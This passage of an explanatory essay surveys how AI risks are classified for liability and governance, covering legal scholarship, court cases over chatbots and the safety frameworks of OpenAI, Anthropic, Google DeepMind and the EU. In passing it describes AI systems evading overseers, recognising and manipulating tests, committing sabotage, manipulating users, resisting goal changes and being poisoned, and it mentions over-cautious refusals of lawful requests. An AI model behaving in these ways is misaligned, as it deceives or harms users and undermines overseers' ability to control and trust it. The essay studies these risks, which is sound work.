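| Is one group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Diffusion of responsibility | Many firms' trading programs interact and crash the stock market, as in 2010 |
| Do its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test a filter leaks onto the internet |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust each other |
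| Do they intend to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference | A company lets a profitable product go on harming its users |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) | Terrorists build a weapon |

Critch and Russell tell a story about a company called X-corp, whose software automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract more users. It ends up attracting users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. One company built the software, so the answer to the scheme's first question is yes. The second answer is also yes, because X-corp has a huge number of users and presumably expects to affect society. Some employees have complained that nobody checks whether the product benefits its users, which gives the company good reason to expect harm. But X-corp wants profit and doesn't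 intend to hurt anyone, so the analyst classifies the risk as wilful indifference.

Before the employees noticed anything, the same software would have counted as "worse than expected". The classification changed because of what the company knew, which is also how the law distinguishes recklessness from negligence. In the story, outside auditors then find nothing wrong, because the software is too complicated for anyone to understand and no law requires it to be understandable. Critch and Russell therefore want regulators to examine such companies continually, as they do food and drug companies, and researchers to build systems that people can interpret.

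The tree has no branch for negligence, though. A company that never studies its product's effects may honestly expect no harm, and it ends up in the same category as one that studied them carefully and was unlucky. A company that cared about its classification would therefore have a reason to avoid studying those effects.

A jailbreak doesn't have a clear place in the tree either. The tree's questions are about the creators' intentions, which would put a jailbreak under wilful indifference if the developer expected serious misuse, and under "worse than expected" if not. But Critch and Russell's description of criminal weaponisation also covers people who repurpose someone else's tool, such as a criminal who loads a delivery drone with explosives. They suggest that the tool's developer scramble the program so that a hacker can't remove its safety check, although they say the known methods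 are too inefficient to be practical. Here the criminal is to blame but the preventive work falls to the developer, so classifying by accountability still requires separate answers to who is to blame and who should act.

### Risky agents without intentions

The tree sorts risks by what people intended, but it is much less clear how to treat the intentions of an AI system. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should not look for intentions in AI systems, because they worry that requiring intent would create a loophole. An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation has to prove that it knew its story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a language model invents a criminal record for the same politician, there is no such state of mind to prove, and the company behind the model might escape liability.

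Ayres and Balkin would close the loophole with two methods that courts already use. A court can presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares people's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they were thinking. In either case the people behind the program are liable, whether for using it to act on their behalf, for designing or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to others when they should have foreseen harm. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human employee with an AI agent.

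Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court decided that prosecutors must show that a person who made threats online understood that the messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

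This argument is convincing about the program but less so about the company that runs it. A developer afraid of lawsuits could have its model refuse many lawful requests, as Anthropic's prototype classifiers did, and its customers would be worse off. Ayres and Balkin would presumably answer that a negligence standard requires only reasonable precautions. They also keep intent as a test for human users. Someone who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, and then publishes it, has acted with malice in the legal sense.

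Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a different view of AI agents. They point to experiments in which agents persist in a goal and develop their own strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they treat legal status and intent as separate questions, so a court could attribute intent to an agent without making it a legal person. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to AI, which narrows the disagreement. But a presumption is easier to apply than a list of factors, which could require a court to assess the kind of evidence that investigators of Mythos 5 found so hard to interpret.

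A more practical difficulty is that there may be no human to hold liable. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. AI agents sometimes act with no such person identifiable. Rajagopalan regards this as a problem of enforcement and doesn't think that making the agents legal persons would solve it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the law themselves, which could help even where nobody can find the owner.

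Objective standards also depend on what a reasonable person could have foreseen. A developer might argue that it couldn't have foreseen a harm because the agent caused it in such a strange way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this excuse would put responsibility in the wrong place. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns of the opposite mistake: jurors who hear that a harm was preventable tend to "substitute hindsight for engineering judgement".

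A Chinese court has accepted part of this approach and rejected another. In 2025 an AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right, and promised to pay him ¥100,000 if it wasn't. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, he sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026, holding that the app's promise didn't express the company's intent and so didn't bind it. Ayres and Balkin, by contrast, say that a company can't escape a contract by pleading ignorance of what its AI agent did. But on harm, the court judged the company by its precautions, much as they recommend.

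### The cheapest way to avoid a harm

Reasonable care is less helpful when several parties could each have prevented the harm. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and so should generally place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. That party is now called the cheapest cost avoider.

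Suppose, purely for illustration, that poisonings involving the chatbot cost $100,000 a year at each pharmacy. A pharmacist who reviews large orders would prevent 80 percent of this for $10,000. A filter would prevent 90 percent, but it costs $40,000 a year to run. The totals for one pharmacy are:

- with neither safeguard, $100,000
- with the pharmacist, $20,000 + $10,000 = $30,000
- with the filter, $10,000 + $40,000 = $50,000

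The pharmacist is the better choice, although the filter prevents more harm. But if the developer can run one filter for a thousand pharmacies at the same price, each pharmacy's share is $40 and the total with the filter falls to $10,040, which makes the developer the cheapest cost avoider. This is a good reason to place duties on AI developers, who can often make one change that covers everybody.

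The calculation doesn't include the poisoner's guilt. He could have avoided the harm at no cost, but making him alone liable would give the pharmacy and the developer no reason to act, and he may be in prison with no money. Calabresi's rule is a way of choosing among the points of intervention, which a list of them doesn't provide. It requires figures that courts seldom have, including a price for a human life. If the two safeguards fail independently, adding the pharmacist to the shared filter would raise the total to $12,040, so under the rule she would be left out, even though she would prevent four fifths of the remaining poisonings.

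A worse danger is that the party who can prevent the harm most easily may be blameless, and may even be the victim. In January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X. The next day she found that X's chatbot, Grok, had publicly posted a version that showed her in a revealing bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed. The woman could have avoided the harm with almost no effort by not posting the photograph, but it would be grossly unfair to give her that duty. An economist could correctly reply that keeping women off social media is a large loss, which the calculation should include. But people object mainly because she did nothing wrong, so fault still matters in assigning responsibility.

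### Jailbreaks and "ordinary abuse"

A manufacturer can share responsibility for the misuse of its product. Car manufacturers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, including abuse that a contract or the law forbids. An owner who overloads a truck is at fault, but the manufacturer knows that some owners will do it and can make the wheels stronger.

Jailbreaks are at least as foreseeable. Ayres and Balkin say that designers of AI systems are responsible for foreseeable misuse, because any reasonable designer knows that some people will try it. On this view, a developer can't defend against a claim just by pointing out that the user broke its terms of service. A user can also get past a safeguard without bad intentions, because a model's safety training can become less effective during a very long conversation.

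This doesn't make the developer liable for every jailbreak. American courts generally judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and an over-cautious filter makes a chatbot much less useful. The word "ordinary" also matters, because using an easy, publicly known trick resembles overloading a truck, while inventing a new attack through hours of expert work is more like cutting the truck's brake lines. A developer that had taken reasonable care should probably not be liable for the new attack. The pharmacy may also have duties, for example if it gave the chatbot permission to place orders.

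Open-weight models are harder to classify because the developer can't repair a safeguard after users have downloaded the model. The developer's main chance to take precautions is before release, when it can already foresee that some users will remove the refusal training.

### What courts have decided

The leading American ruling on chatbot design is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss claims that included strict liability and negligence, according to the National Law Review, and rejected the companies' general argument that software can't be a product, as Chambers reports. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* adds that the case raised the question of whether Google could be liable as the maker of a component,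 roughly the position of the developer behind the pharmacy's chatbot. But the court was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead, and the companies later settled without admitting liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. The case also leaves open what a developer owes when a user jailbreaks a chatbot, because the boy hadn't done so.

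Lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 bear more directly on this question. Victims' families and survivors say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

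These defences concern different questions. If OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the attack, it was probably not negligent, and if ChatGPT isn't a product, strict product liability doesn't apply. The argument about criminal use relies on the gunman's intent, which makes him blameworthy but doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have taken more care. In late November 2026, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

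The strength of safeguards is also an issue for the woman suing over Grok, who claims that its developer, xAI, abandoned industry-standard safeguards that would have prevented the image. If that is true, the case resembles Critch and Russell's wilful indifference more than an accident or ordinary misuse. According to *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026), a federal judge in California refused in September 2026 to pause or transfer a proposed class action over such images. The ruling did not decide liability.

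In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints describe some of its guardrails as easy to get around. On this theory, a developer can be liable for a weak safeguard because of what it promised the public, regardless of who gets past the safeguard or why. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, in which no human intended harm.

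Legislators may settle this question first. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would apply product liability to developers and make businesses that deploy AI liable if they misuse it, according to the National Law Review. A year later, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If such a law passed, courts would still have to decide how a developer and a malicious user should share the cost, and the developer will usually be the only one with enough money to pay.

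## What regulators and AI companies actually sort by

Courts mostly deal with harm after it happens. Governments and AI companies also have to decide beforehand which models to test and what to require of them, and the documents they use for this show which categories they find workable. One way to compare the documents is to look up the same risk in each, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

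### Three public documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, groups risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable behaviour and loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy). This is close to the split into accident, misuse and structure. Malicious use depends on a person's intent, malfunctions on what goes wrong with the AI system, and systemic risks on harm to society at large. "Malfunction" sounds less blameless than "accident", but it covers both a chatbot that invents a dose and a system that evades its overseers. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated these because only the second is likely to try to get round a safeguard.

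Bengio and colleagues group risks partly by intent and responses mostly by point of intervention. They put biological weapons under malicious use, for example, but that category doesn't imply a particular measure. They discuss responses in another part of their report, which covers developers' risk management, technical safeguards, open-weight models and society's resilience.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* in 2024 as voluntary guidance. It lists twelve risks alphabetically, starting with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most are named for a kind of content or harm. If the pharmacy's chatbot invents a dose for the customer with a headache, that is "confabulation", while its help for the poisoner is closer to "dangerous, violent, or hateful content". Both labels describe what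 the chatbot produced, not what the customer wanted. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the twelve risks into technical risks, misuse by people and societal risks, with data privacy in all three.

NIST suggests just over 200 actions for managing these risks. For weapons information, it suggests preparing a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model, and setting minimum thresholds that a system must meet before release. It also suggests setting minimum thresholds for confabulation and dangerous content, so this action covers both deliberate and accidental harm.

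The EU starts with the model. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a rough proxy for capability. The Act also uses "systemic" in a different sense, to cover any large-scale threat to things like public health or security, including a deliberate attack.

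The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of such models a voluntary way to show they are meeting their duties. It names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These are mainly kinds of harm, and the CBRN category explicitly includes accidents as well as attacks.

The Code also has separate lists of the capabilities, propensities and affordances that might produce these harms. Stix and colleagues use the same three terms. Finding security holes is a capability, a model's resistance to changes in its goals is a propensity, and access to tools is an affordance.

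An agent that deliberately wipes a company's database needs the skill, the tendency and the access. Removing any one of these would prevent the damage, so the lists are useful for finding places to intervene.

A developer that follows the Code must work out how its model could contribute to a biological attack, test the model, and define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The Code gives a single list of example safeguards for all four risks, including filtering training data, training the model to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs, and releasing it to vetted users first.

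### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

AI companies rely heavily on capability thresholds. A company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company applies stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria for including a capability, none of which concerns who might intend the harm. The danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

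In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A criminal could use this ability, and so could a misaligned agent or one that had misunderstood its task.

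OpenAI had begun to strengthen its safeguards in August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also monitored the model's chain of thought for risky actions and misalignment, even during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing.

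OpenAI still separates misuse from misalignment once a model has crossed a capability threshold. It discusses Astra's robustness against "cyber abuse" under one heading and its alignment and monitoring under another. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 framework also listed safeguards against misuse, safeguards against misalignment, and security controls separately. So intent helps determine how OpenAI responds once a model's capabilities require it to act.

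The five criteria also exclude some risks. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it in 2025, saying that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many of the remedies lie with society but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

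A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. This one covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. These are the same four risks as in the EU's Code, so the new list probably reflects the law more than new evidence about persuasion.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

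Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic recommends what any developer whose model reaches it should be able to show.

| Threshold | Who might cause the harm | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training | Neither using the model nor stealing its weights makes them much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
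| Help with new types of such weapons | Well-funded teams | The same, to a higher standard |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system | It won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research in key fields, including AI | Users, the developer's own staff or the AI system | None of them is likely to cause a catastrophe |

The first two thresholds concern misuse and the third concerns misalignment, so Anthropic's policy follows intent more closely than OpenAI's three areas do. Where a model could help with known biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and protection of the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met its goal of building an internal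 method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme.

The policy calls for different evidence about misalignment, for example that a model can't commit sabotage unnoticed or has no tendency to deceive people. Anthropic says it can't guarantee success against either misuse or misalignment, because malicious users keep adapting and AI systems may learn to recognise tests and manipulate them.

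The two categories still overlap. The long chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a separate claim about deliberately engineered misalignment. Data poisoning would belong there.

The research threshold goes further and covers everyone. Anthropic thinks that by then even malicious insiders with maximal access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and it wants controls that bind its own chief executive. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by both kinds of insider, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

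None of the four thresholds is for structural risk, but competition affects how firmly the policy binds Anthropic. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective explains why a company would write such a rule. The rule also resembles the behavior Krueger warned about, in which a company in a race justifies weaker precautions.

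Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version from September 2025, uses intent most openly. It sorts "critical capability levels" into misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Help with biological weapons comes under misuse. A model that reaches that level needs better protection for its weights and, before release, a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. Under misalignment, Google DeepMind looks for models that understand their own situation and can act covertly, and it proposes to monitor their reasoning. The research category covers both kinds of risk, since people could misuse a model that speeds up AI research, and the model could also do harm that nobody directed.

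### Revisions since the summer of 2026

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Much of it dates from 2023, and models have begun to reach its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The intrusion into Hugging Face had also shown that a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening the company's safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

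By November, OpenAI was presenting its safeguards by stage, which is a form of sorting by point of intervention. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for containing models during research, testing their alignment and watching their behaviour during internal use, and protecting against both misuse and misalignment after release. Misuse appears by name only in the last stage, when the public can use the model.

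OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, applies a similar idea to the law. It proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them, and users to secure the systems each controls. The pharmacy would be responsible for what its agent can access, and the developer for the model.

Anthropic's research threshold has become a current concern. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress fit into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which better algorithms and more computing are together worth a ninefold increase in scale. At double the pace, the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

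*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a financial filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this judgement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy counts the acceleration Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

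But the difference may affect whether the company needs an outside review. The policy requires one when a risk report covers a model above this threshold and leaves out important information. It isn't obvious that this requirement applies when the company as a whole has met the threshold but no particular model has.

The threshold is also hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) said in February that concluding a model had not reached an earlier version of it required more subjective judgements than the company would like. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always notice past accelerations immediately. The company is considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

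### Connecting sources of risk to measures

People who write technical standards need to connect each risk to something an engineer can do. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote a catalogue for this purpose and put it in the public domain so that anyone could copy the text into a standard. It lists risk sources, meaning anything that could give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and risk management measures, meaning anything designed to lower risk.

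The catalogue groups sources of risk and measures under shared headings. These include stages such as model development and deployment, model properties such as deception, and harms such as weapons and loss of privacy. Gipiškis and colleagues say the headings are for searching and are not a taxonomy. They expect an engineer to use the sources as a checklist, choose measures, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat the process if it isn't.

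The connection is fairly loose, because the catalogue describes each measure without saying when to use it. This was deliberate, since different regulators will want different rules. Readers must decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues think this is the hardest step, and it takes moral as well as technical judgement. Engineers in older industries can often look up an approved limit in a standard, but developers of general-purpose AI can't.

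Some measures are also risk sources. A benchmark that misses a dangerous ability might persuade a developer to release the model, for example.

### What experts have not agreed on

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI is far from having numerical risk limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is.

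Two models with the same knowledge of biology can pose very different risks if only vetted laboratories can use one and anyone can download the other. A threshold based only on capability applies equally to both. Ziosi and colleagues also consider capability thresholds poorly suited to harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. The chatbot's fatal advice about painkillers might not reach any company's threshold either, since the companies' frameworks are about catastrophes.

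Developers also disagree about what to compare a new model with. Many estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise unnoticed this way. If every model were allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the eighth new model would be more than twice as risky as the original (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Anthropic tries to limit this problem by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks and requiring its board and an oversight trust to approve a report that depends heavily on marginal risk.

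Sorting by intent has its own gaps. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Sorting by point of intervention is difficult where one company's system connects to another's, because there is no standard method for listing who is responsible there. A pharmacy and its supplier could each assume that the other was screening the chatbot's answers. However the categories are defined, companies may try to get their systems into one with fewer duties.

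Ziosi and colleagues group safeguards by whether they apply to data, models, whole systems or the surrounding ecosystem. They group open problems by whether experts lack scientific agreement, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply what is already agreed. They also name who should work on each problem. For example, they place anticipating misuse in the third group and assign it to developers' security teams, security experts from other fields and independent researchers.

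### The common pattern

Most of these documents use more than one scheme, each for a different purpose. They usually name risks after the kind of harm or the type of attacker, while when a company has to act depends largely on the model's capability. They mostly group safeguards by where they apply, such as in the training data, at the model's outputs or around its tools.

Misuse and misalignment stay separate mainly where developers have to argue that a safeguard will work, because a user who searches for jailbreaks and a model that recognises tests require different evidence. Amodei (2026) makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them, while keeping control of it depends on careful training, looking inside the model, and a willingness to hold it back.

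Structural risks get the least attention in the company frameworks because companies check their thresholds by testing individual models. No such test would show, for example, that every pharmacy is about to lay off its pharmacists.

The pattern is evidence of what people find practical, but not of what works best. The companies face many of the same laws and read one another's policies, so they could all have made the same mistake.
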